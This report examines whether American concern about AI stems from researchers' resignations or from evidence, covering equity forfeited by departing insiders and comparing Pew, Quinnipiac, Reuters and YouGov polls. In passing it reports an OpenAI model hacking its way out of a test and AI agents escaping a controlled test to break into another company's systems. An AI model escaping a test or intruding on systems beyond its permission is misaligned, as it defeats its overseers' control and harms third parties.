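# Is public concern about AI driven by insiders' resignations and sacrifices rather than by evidence?

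## Which insiders resigned over AI risk, and what did they give up?

Since 2023, a number of researchers have quit the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems and have warned the public about the work they left behind. Most came from OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the chatbot Claude; and Google, which owns the laboratory Google DeepMind. They warned about AI risk, the possibility of serious harm from AI. One worried about advertising in chatbots, and several worried about human extinction. Some gave up company shares to leave or risked losing them by speaking out.

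On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The thread had more than 100 million views by the next day, far more than any earlier resignation post, and politicians in the United States and Britain were soon talking about it. Some sceptics concluded more generally that people worry about AI because insiders (current or former employees of a company that develops advanced AI) resign dramatically and make sacrifices, and that evidence has little to do with it.

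### Three claims in one

That conclusion combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that resignations make the public concerned. The second is that the concern has no basis apart from the insiders' word. The third is that a person's sacrifice is no evidence that their warning is true. Someone could accept the first claim and still think the concern well founded, just as a fire alarm empties a building whether or not there is a fire. The concern could also be right even if sacrifice is worthless as evidence, if good evidence came from somewhere else.

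The British science writer Philip Ball has come closest to arguing in print that insiders' resignations and sacrifices, rather than evidence, drive public concern about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon was sincere but saw no inside knowledge in what he said. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to a recent case in which an OpenAI model had hacked its way out of a test, a story Ball says he could have made up himself. Ball also criticized Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research aimed at making AI systems act as their makers intend), for putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Ball thought the number had no basis. A month later, he wrote in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that a junior researcher's resignation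 had sparked the whole debate, and that hardly anyone had asked what the insiders' authority rested on.

Even Ball's position is narrower than the full claim. He allows that Coxon's posts may have been the last straw when unease was already growing. He disputes the fear of extinction, but calls fraud, deepfakes and AI-made child abuse images real dangers that need urgent legislation. The technology journalist Karl Bode draws a similar distinction. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he called the extinction warning "completely unsubstantiated" and blamed an advertising-funded press, but he also thought that criminals could well use AI agents to attack a power grid or develop a bioweapon, and that automated hacking had reached a frightening new stage.

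Other critics accept that the resignation caused the alarm but add that somebody planned it. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described a long-standing believer in AI doom who chose his timing with the help of a like-minded network. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reported that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, used the term "psy op", and that the researcher Parker Thayer saw a well-funded publicity operation in support of regulation. By contrast, Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are largely responsible for spreading the "psyop" story.

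People who take AI risk seriously also tend to credit Coxon with triggering the surge in public concern. In *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that public attention had surged after his post and that AI company chiefs had added to it by calling for a slowdown. Lambert (2026) makes the causal claim in the title of *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he believes the events of the preceding months had already made the public ready to react. There is wide agreement that Coxon triggered the surge, but much less about what had made the public receptive.

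A day after the posts, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Coxon had resigned two months before his shares would have vested. Mills thought the disclosure raised the stakes of the resignation. Whether that is right depends partly on what Coxon lost, and working that out requires some knowledge of how these companies pay people.

### What an employee stands to lose

Equity means shares, or rights to shares, that a company gives employees as part of their pay. The company typically promises a block of shares at hiring, which then vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments. Most schemes have a minimum period, the "cliff", before which nothing vests.

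Suppose a hypothetical researcher's contract promises $800,000 of shares over four years, with a cliff at six months. She gets nothing if she leaves before the cliff, when she receives $100,000 worth of shares, and the rest follow gradually. The contract normally fixes the number of shares rather than their price, so if the company triples in value during her first year, the whole grant is worth $2.4 million. Leaving a fast-growing company early can therefore mean giving up a lot of money, even for someone who could get the same salary elsewhere.

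Headlines about insiders who "gave up equity" can refer to quite different losses. Vested shares already belong to the employee, who ordinarily keeps them after leaving unless an unusual contract puts them at risk. Unvested shares are pay for work not yet done. Nearly everyone who changes jobs forfeits some, and the new employer often makes up the difference. Resigning can also affect future pay. A researcher who joins a rival laboratory may lose nothing, while one who leaves the industry gives up a very large income. Finally, resigning can affect a person's standing in the field, including colleagues' good opinion and other companies' willingness to hire her. Nobody can measure that in money, and a public resignation can raise her standing as well as lower it, since it also makes her better known.

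The table below covers the best-known cases. The view counts for Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma come from a Fortune article, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the count for Coxon comes from a technology blogger's post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

| Insider | Position | Left | Stated reason | Known cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Senior researcher, Google | May 2023 | Wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers | End of a late-career post; no known loss of shares | New York Times interview, worldwide coverage |
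| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | May 2024 | Gave no warning on leaving | A leading position; no known loss of shares | Worldwide coverage |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of a safety team, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had come second to products | Future pay at OpenAI; joined Anthropic the same month | 6.1 million views |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | No longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly | Risked vested equity, about 85% of family wealth; kept it | Vox and New York Times coverage |
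| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI | November 2024, announced January 2025 | Alarm at the pace of development | Future pay at OpenAI | Posts on X, press coverage |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | A world "in peril", and pressure on values | Future pay; planned to leave the field | About 1 million views in 48 hours; over 7 million by other accounts |
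| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Future pay at OpenAI | New York Times essay |
| Jacob Coxon | Model-training researcher, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | A race towards self-improving AI | All his Anthropic equity, none of it vested; pay in the industry | 169 million views by 13 September |

### Hinton, Sutskever and Leike

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had left Google after a decade there. He used to think that machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more, but no longer did. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton puts the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20%. The Times article suggested that he had left to criticise Google. Hinton corrected this the same day, saying he had left so that he could talk about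 the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly.

Hinton's resignation was a modest sacrifice. He was 75 and gave his age as one of his reasons for leaving. Ten years earlier, he had sold his small company to Google for tens of millions of dollars. His scientific reputation was already very secure, and the Nobel prize that people now mention when they cite his warning came in October 2024, well after he left.

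Ilya Sutskever is a weaker example of someone resigning over AI risk than his usual place on such lists suggests. He co-founded OpenAI and, as a board member, helped to briefly remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Lichtenberg says he left the following May amid disputes over how much priority safety should have. That may well be so, but people have read a great deal into a departure about which Sutskever said very little. His farewell message contained no warning. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, safely and to everyone's benefit. A month later he founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

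Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Sutskever, said a lot more. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. In a series of posts on 17 May 2024, Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This is testimony about conditions inside a company, so it is easier to check than Hinton's forecast. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar work. He lost whatever OpenAI shares had not yet vested and presumably got Anthropic shares when he joined.

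### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

On the day of Leike's posts, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why so few people had spoken like this before. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which permanently forbade them to criticise the company. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed, so they could not explain why they kept quiet.

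The agreement had force because employees who declined to sign stood to lose vested equity, which was pay for work they had already done. At the time, OpenAI granted equity as "profit participation units", which entitled the holder to a share of future profits, rather than as ordinary shares. Piper followed up a few days later with company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel vested units and to exclude people from the occasional sales at which staff could turn units into cash. The second power mattered nearly as much as the first, since a stake in a private company isn't worth much if its owner can never sell it.

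Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he added that it was hard to value and that the family was doing fine. Kevin Roose of The New York Times later put the sum at about $1.7 million. Together, the two figures imply that the family had about $2 million and was prepared to keep only about $300,000 of it. Both figures are rough, but the order of magnitude is clear enough, and no other insider is known to have risked so large a share of their existing wealth.

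The company backed down within a week. Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper's documents included incorporation papers that contained these powers and had Altman's signature. OpenAI then told former employees that they could keep their vested units whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement clause.

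Kokotajlo kept his equity, so accounts in which he "gave up" millions are wrong about the outcome. He did decide to give the money up, though. When he refused to sign, he had every reason to think he would lose it, and he could not have known that a journalist would get hold of the paperwork.

### The right to warn

Kokotajlo then helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton endorsed the letter along with two other prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

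The signatories listed risks that ran from deeper inequality and misinformation to loss of control over AI systems and possibly human extinction. They argued mainly that AI companies know a good deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have financial reasons to keep it to themselves, and that governments have few means of making them share it. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

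They therefore asked companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and never to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent body;
- to let staff raise concerns in public so long as they protect trade secrets;
- to refrain from retaliating against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

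Until May 2024, OpenAI employees who wanted to issue a warning when they left had to risk their vested equity. The company then changed its terms, which largely removed that risk. Kokotajlo resigned before the change, so he stood to lose much more money by speaking out than employees who left OpenAI after it.

Insiders can also warn about AI without resigning. In July 2026, a far larger group of employees at several AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately, and they did not have to give up their jobs or equity to do so. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, counts more than 1,300. The number probably grew between the two counts.

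### Adler, Sharma and Hitzig

Steven Adler spent four years on safety at OpenAI, including work on tests for dangerous capabilities. He left in mid-November 2024 but announced it only in late January 2025, when he wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him. He called the race towards artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble. He wrote that no laboratory had a solution to alignment, and that the faster the companies raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. There is no public record that he gave up anything beyond his salary and the usual unvested shares.

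Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported in mid-February 2026 on two more researchers, at OpenAI and Anthropic, who had publicly resigned within the past week. Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team. His resignation letter, which he posted on X on 9 February, was only partly about AI risk. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a whole set of connected crises. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he gave no particulars. He wanted to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry. If he has kept to that plan, his main sacrifice is a senior AI researcher's income for as long as he stays away.

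Zoë Hitzig, an economist and published poet, resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. She worried that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts believing it had nothing to sell them, and that relying on advertising would put pressure on the company to exploit what they had said. She did not object to advertising as such, and she did not leave over extinction or loss of control. Including her in a count of eight "researchers who quit over AI risk" is correct if AI risk is defined broadly, but misleading if readers take it to mean that all eight feared human extinction.

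### Coxon

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His work made models more capable, whereas Leike, Adler and Sharma had all worked on safety. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. According to Ramkumar (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears*, the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story, he had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. But he left because he had concluded that no company can responsibly develop AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down.

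He complained that OpenAI staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan quotes him, and that Anthropic staff understood the stakes but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would be as careful. He feared AI systems that improve themselves, and told Ramkumar that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He did not allege misconduct at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Two Anthropic colleagues publicly backed parts of his account within a day.

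Coxon says he left Anthropic after four months with no equity, because equity there starts to vest after six. Others make his stay shorter. Tenbarge puts it at about six weeks, or a few months at most, and Goertzel notes that reports range from six weeks to four months. paddo gives both four months and a starting date in July, which cannot both be right, because 1 July to 8 September is only ten weeks. Coxon was two months from vesting by his own account and more than four months away by the shortest estimate. On every account, he left before his equity began to vest and received no Anthropic shares.

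Mills gives no figure for the grant, so it is hard to say how much the shares would have been worth. The timing was still expensive. Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, so someone who cared only about money would have kept quiet until after the listing.

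Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, however, one of the two companies he accused of recklessness. OpenAI is preparing its own stock market listing, reportedly at more than $1 trillion. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation, which is true, but he still has a financial interest in OpenAI's. That stake would presumably lose value if his preferred remedies were adopted, which include a possible temporary ban on making models more capable.

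His other losses depend on what he does next. Ramkumar reported that he was quitting the industry altogether, which would make future pay by far his largest loss. Goertzel, citing an interview with TIME, says that Coxon hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI. Such jobs pay much less than training models at Anthropic. His resignation seems to have both helped and hurt his reputation. Lambert describes an outpouring of support from established researchers who knew him, but also personal attacks from several camps.

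Joe Benton of Anthropic, who had vouched for Coxon's account, and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind also left in the same week. Both moved to independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

### Reach and cost

The audience for Coxon's thread passed 100 million overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). Mills saw a figure of 115 million on the evening of 9 September, Forlini (2026) saw more than 150 million the following afternoon, and paddo saw 169 million, with 790,000 likes, on 13 September.

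Published view counts for Sharma's letter conflict. Lichtenberg gives roughly 1 million views and about 5,000 reposts after 48 hours, while other accounts say over 7 million views. Both could be accurate for different dates, since posts keep gaining views for weeks. A second source would still be useful, because the Fortune article carries a note that its journalists used generative AI for research. paddo also gives about 1 million, but cites Fortune elsewhere in the same post, so the agreement may not be worth much. Coxon's thread had far more views on either figure. At just under two days old, it had around 150 times the views that Lichtenberg reports for Sharma's letter at a similar age. Coxon's 169 million views are still about 24 times the higher figure for Sharma.

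The eight cases show no obvious relation between how much people gave up and how large an audience they reached. Kokotajlo took the greatest known financial risk of anyone in the table, and Hinton had by far the most distinguished career, but the largest audience was for a man in his twenties who had forfeited shares he did not yet own. Eight cases that differ in so many other ways can't prove much.

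The order of events in September supports the same conclusion. Mills broke the news of the forfeited equity late on the day after the resignation, when the thread already had its 115 million views. Readers before then knew that Coxon had left a desirable job, which is a sacrifice of a kind, but very few can have known about the shares.

These numbers also measure less than they appear to. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg wrote of 100 million accounts, but X counts views, and one account can produce several. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so the total includes views by people who scrolled past, people who had feared AI for years, and people who opened the thread to make fun of it.

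## Did public concern rise after the resignations?

Unlike view counts, opinion polls can show whether people changed their minds, provided that a pollster asked the same question before and after. American concern about AI rose steeply in 2023 and, on some measures, again between spring 2025 and spring 2026. In the weeks after Coxon's post, the result on one of the two most useful repeated questions fell by two points and the other rose by three, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Fear of human extinction may have grown more than that, but the polls on it are much harder to compare.

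### What a fair comparison needs

A pollster can check for a change in public opinion by asking similar samples of people the same question before and after an event. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, opinion probably changed in between.

A poll estimates a whole country's opinion from a thousand or so people, and a different thousand would, by chance, have answered a little differently. Pollsters express this variation as a margin of error. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95 samples in 100 will land within that distance of the true figure. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 3.1 points. The real margin is usually wider because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population, and the uneven weights add noise, which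 statisticians call the design effect.

A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both polls have sampling error. The margin for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so two polls with margins of 3 points give a margin of 4.2 points for the difference. A three-point rise between two such polls could easily appear even if nobody had changed their mind.

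The wording of a poll question can change the result far more than chance does, and the margin of error doesn't account for wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI between 19 and 23 March 2026. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked people to select any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, and only 47% selected "concerned". The gap reflects the different questions rather than a sudden drop in concern. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, whereas YouGov's respondents could also choose "cautious", as 54% did, or "skeptical".

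Comparing polls can mislead even when the same company ran them. In a September 2026 Ipsos poll for Reuters, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% said that AI was bad for society, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The 18-point difference is not reliable evidence that concern rose, because half of the Reuters respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the October poll picked good or bad.

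Comparing different polls can just as easily produce a false fall in concern. In May 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In September, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put the figure at 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Read as a trend, these figures would mean that Americans became less worried about AI while the warnings multiplied. The two polls also differ on who worries most. In YouGov's, people over 65 were the most likely to say "too fast", while in AP-NORC's, the under-30s were more concerned than the over-60s.

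Polls can still show the general mood. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that ask about AI in different ways and finds more negative than positive views in all five. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it, and the share with a positive view can fall as low as 9%. A change of a few points is therefore meaningful only within a single survey series.

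### The departures before Coxon

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has the longest useful series of polls on concern about AI. It asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in summer 2023 and stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026.

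The 2021 question had a longer preamble about computer programs that learn human tasks (Pew Research Center, 2026), so that first figure isn't strictly comparable with the later ones. The wording has been the same since December 2022, so the Pew readings before and after each group of departures can be compared.

| Departures | More concerned than excited, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
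| Hinton, May 2023 | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) | +14 |
| Kokotajlo, Sutskever and Leike, April–May 2024 | 52% (August 2023) | 51% (August 2024) | −1 |
| Adler, announced January 2025 | 51% (August 2024) | 50% (June 2025) | −1 |
| Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026 | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |

Concern rises clearly only in Hinton's row, but it should rise in every row if resignations were its main driver. The latest Pew survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. For a change between two surveys of that size, the margin is about 2.5 points, so the small movements in the other rows could all be sampling error.

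The 14-point jump is far too big to be chance, and Hinton's departure falls within the same period, but so do many other events. ChatGPT was two weeks old when Pew did its December 2022 survey, and most Americans had not yet tried it. Over the next eight months, OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Pew has one reading from before these events and one from after, so its data can't show whether Hinton's departure caused most of the rise or almost none of it.

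Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The resignations don't easily explain this difference. Younger people may have seen more of the resignation posts, which appeared on X, but newspapers and television also covered the departures, and it is hard to see why more insider warnings would make people aged 50 to 64 less worried.

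Gallup's series with Bentley University supports the idea even less. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, even though Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Adler had all left OpenAI in the meantime, most of them to wide coverage. It rose back to 39% in 2026. Pew's series was flat while Gallup's fell by nine points, which is a reason not to rely on either alone. Pew asks about feelings and Gallup about effects, so people who stayed nervous about AI while finding it more useful than they expected could account for both results. Concern did not grow in either series over the period when most of the OpenAI departures took place.

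Quinnipiac's polling offers more support for a rise. Quinnipiac asked respondents whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in their "day-to-day life". *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2025) reports that 44% expected more harm in April 2025. In March 2026, 55% did. The published margins of error are 2.5 points for the earlier poll and 3.3 for the later one, but only the later figure includes the design effect. Assuming a similar effect in 2025 raises the earlier margin to about 3.1 points and gives a margin of 4.5 points for the change, well below the 11-point rise.

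Sharma and Hitzig resigned about six weeks before Quinnipiac's March interviews, so their resignations could explain some of the rise in pessimism, but not much. The two readings are eleven months apart, Sharma's letter had a far smaller audience than Coxon's thread, and Hitzig's complaint was about advertising. On balance, the pessimists also gained more from undecided people than from hopeful ones, which suggests a slower shift. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%.

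Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, also found a rise in concern, over a longer period. Since 2020 it has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks, such as job loss and loss of privacy. The share choosing the statement about risks rose from about 33% to 49%.

Public concern about AI did not clearly rise between early and mid-2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same people in February and March and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years was 41.9% in the first survey and 39.5% in the second, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the average change was a fall of 1.4 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 5.1 to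 a rise of 2.3. Unlike a difference between two separate samples, this change can't come from having reached different people. The same people's opposition to data centres near their homes rose by 12 points over those months, so the survey could detect a real change of opinion.

Annenberg's first survey wave began a week after Sharma and Hitzig left, so it can't show what the public thought before their resignations. The survey does cover the months before Coxon's September post, when general pessimism about AI was steady, or possibly easing a little.

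### After Coxon's post

Quinnipiac University published its next AI poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September, three weeks after the resignation. In it, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The pollsters called this "little changed".

The two-point drop is smaller than March's margin of error of 3.3 points, so it is within sampling error however many people Quinnipiac interviewed in September. If the sample was about as large as in March, the margin for the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three. Three points is about eight million adults, so the polls could have missed a rise that campaigners would welcome, but not a jump as large as the one Pew recorded in 2023.

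However, the Quinnipiac question is poorly suited to measuring concern about losing control of AI, which is what Coxon warned about. Someone could be terrified by his thread and still tell Quinnipiac that AI does her more good than harm from day to day, because it helps with her spreadsheets. The question would also miss a change in someone who already expected more harm than good and now expects a catastrophe. A flat result is therefore weaker evidence against a Coxon effect than it looks.

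The Reuters/Ipsos series comes closest to a before-and-after comparison because its polls on either side of the resignation are only a month apart. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported that 39% of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters first asked the question in March 2026. The later interviews ended on 20 September, twelve days after the post.

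The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin of error for the change is 4.2 points, and the three-point rise is within it. If opinion had not changed, about one pair of polls in six would still differ by at least three points. On these numbers alone, a real rise is more likely than not, and it was probably small. The "new high" in the headline adds little, since the series was only six months old and had few earlier readings.

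YouGov reported a faster rise in concern in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which presents its poll with The Economist of 18–21 September. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov polls on AI often, so its judgement deserves some weight. But the party figures cover a single weekend, so they can't show how fast concern was rising or whether the rise began before 8 September. YouGov's British arm also concluded that concern was rising in its own country, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published on 18 September after what it called "a series of warnings" that week.

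The later polls don't show whether any September rise lasted. In October, six weeks after the resignation, the public was still gloomy, with 57% saying AI was bad for society. Roser's comparison in November also shows this, though it includes Pew's survey from June. Neither result can be compared with Reuters' 36% and 39%, because the questions differ. Only later Reuters polls asking the same question could show whether people returned to their August opinions once the resignation was out of the news.

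### Fear of extinction

Polls about extinction fit Coxon's warning much better, and they produced dramatic headlines in September, but nearly every pollster words the question differently. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll for Politico in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of that. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Before the resignation, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, had reported a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction. In March 2026, YouGov had found 41% concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

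| When | Pollster | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
| 2025 | YouGov | A similar question | 43% concerned |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Whether AI is likely to end humanity | 53% likely |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
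| September 2026 | Politico | The risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

The questions' wording explains the differences in the table better than a change in opinion does. If the table showed a trend, fear of extinction would have halved between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than doubled by September. A person has to make a forecast to call extinction likely, but she can see a moderate risk if she merely thinks it a serious possibility. She can also be somewhat concerned about something she thinks very improbable, as many airline passengers are about crashing. Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with, because "could" and "potentially" both soften it and a threat to survival may fall short of extinction.

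People have complained about such wording for years. YouGov's early question began "How concerned, if at all, are you". In a discussion of the 46% result under *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepted that YouGov was a reputable pollster but thought the phrasing probably biased the answers. A biased question can still show a trend if the bias stays the same. Quinnipiac's 73% can't yet show one, because neither its April 2025 nor its March 2026 release on AI included a question about survival.

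Some people still described the September figures as a change. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote up the Politico poll for the technology site Futurism. The "now" in the headline suggests that most Americans were not terrified before, but a single poll can't show that. Seeing a moderate risk also isn't the same as being terrified.

The best evidence for a real rise in fear of extinction comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is much too large to be due to chance. If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, that rise alone would add nearly five points to the national figure.

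Those two dates are more than three years apart, so the rise could have come at any time in between. Responses to the March 2026 question about "a technology" hint that much of it was recent. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should logically also fear that a technology will, and 46% of Democrats were concerned about that in March, so their concern about AI was probably not much higher. This is only a hint, because liberals and Democrats are overlapping but different groups, and respondents don't always answer logically. Even if it is right, much of the rise could have come at any time in the six months after March, and Coxon's post came at the very end of that period.

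The political split also makes it less likely that resignations alone explain public concern. Conservatives could read the same thread and watch the same interviews, but on average they were no more worried than in 2023. If insiders' warnings moved liberals, the effect must have depended on something about the audience.

Most of the insiders who warned about human extinction fear losing control of AI systems. Three weeks after the most widely seen warning of that kind, Quinnipiac asked people to choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that this was not their only worry.

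### Separating Coxon from the rest of September

Suppose that concern really did go up by three points between August and September, as the Reuters figures suggest. Coxon would be only one of several possible causes. Within a few months of his post:

- OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems;
- employees of AI companies signed the July letter on slowing development;
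- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of the chance of human extinction;
- Joe Benton and Josh Engels left Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Trump objected that it would help China;
- candidates in the midterm elections of 3 November campaigned over data centres.

Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but not the resignation. Reuters mentioned both the resignation and the escaped agents. Comparing August with September measures the combined effect of all these events, along with any change that would have happened anyway. To separate these effects, researchers usually check whether opinions also changed in a similar group that missed the event. Such a group would be hard to find here because the post had so large an audience.

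Some of these events may also have been consequences of the post. If company leaders called for a slowdown partly because Coxon had made it awkward not to, then Coxon indirectly influenced the people who became worried after hearing them. Whether that concern was "driven by a resignation" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. Critics such as Ball seem to mean something more direct, that the drama of the departure itself alarms people.

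Pollsters could have separated the causes a little by asking whether people had heard of the resignation. Reuters asked a similar question, and 69% said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. That shows that the argument over AI safety had reached well beyond X, but the question was about companies rather than Coxon's resignation. Even a question about Coxon by name would have needed careful interpretation, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it. People who had heard of him might well be more concerned than everyone else even if he hadn't changed any of their minds.

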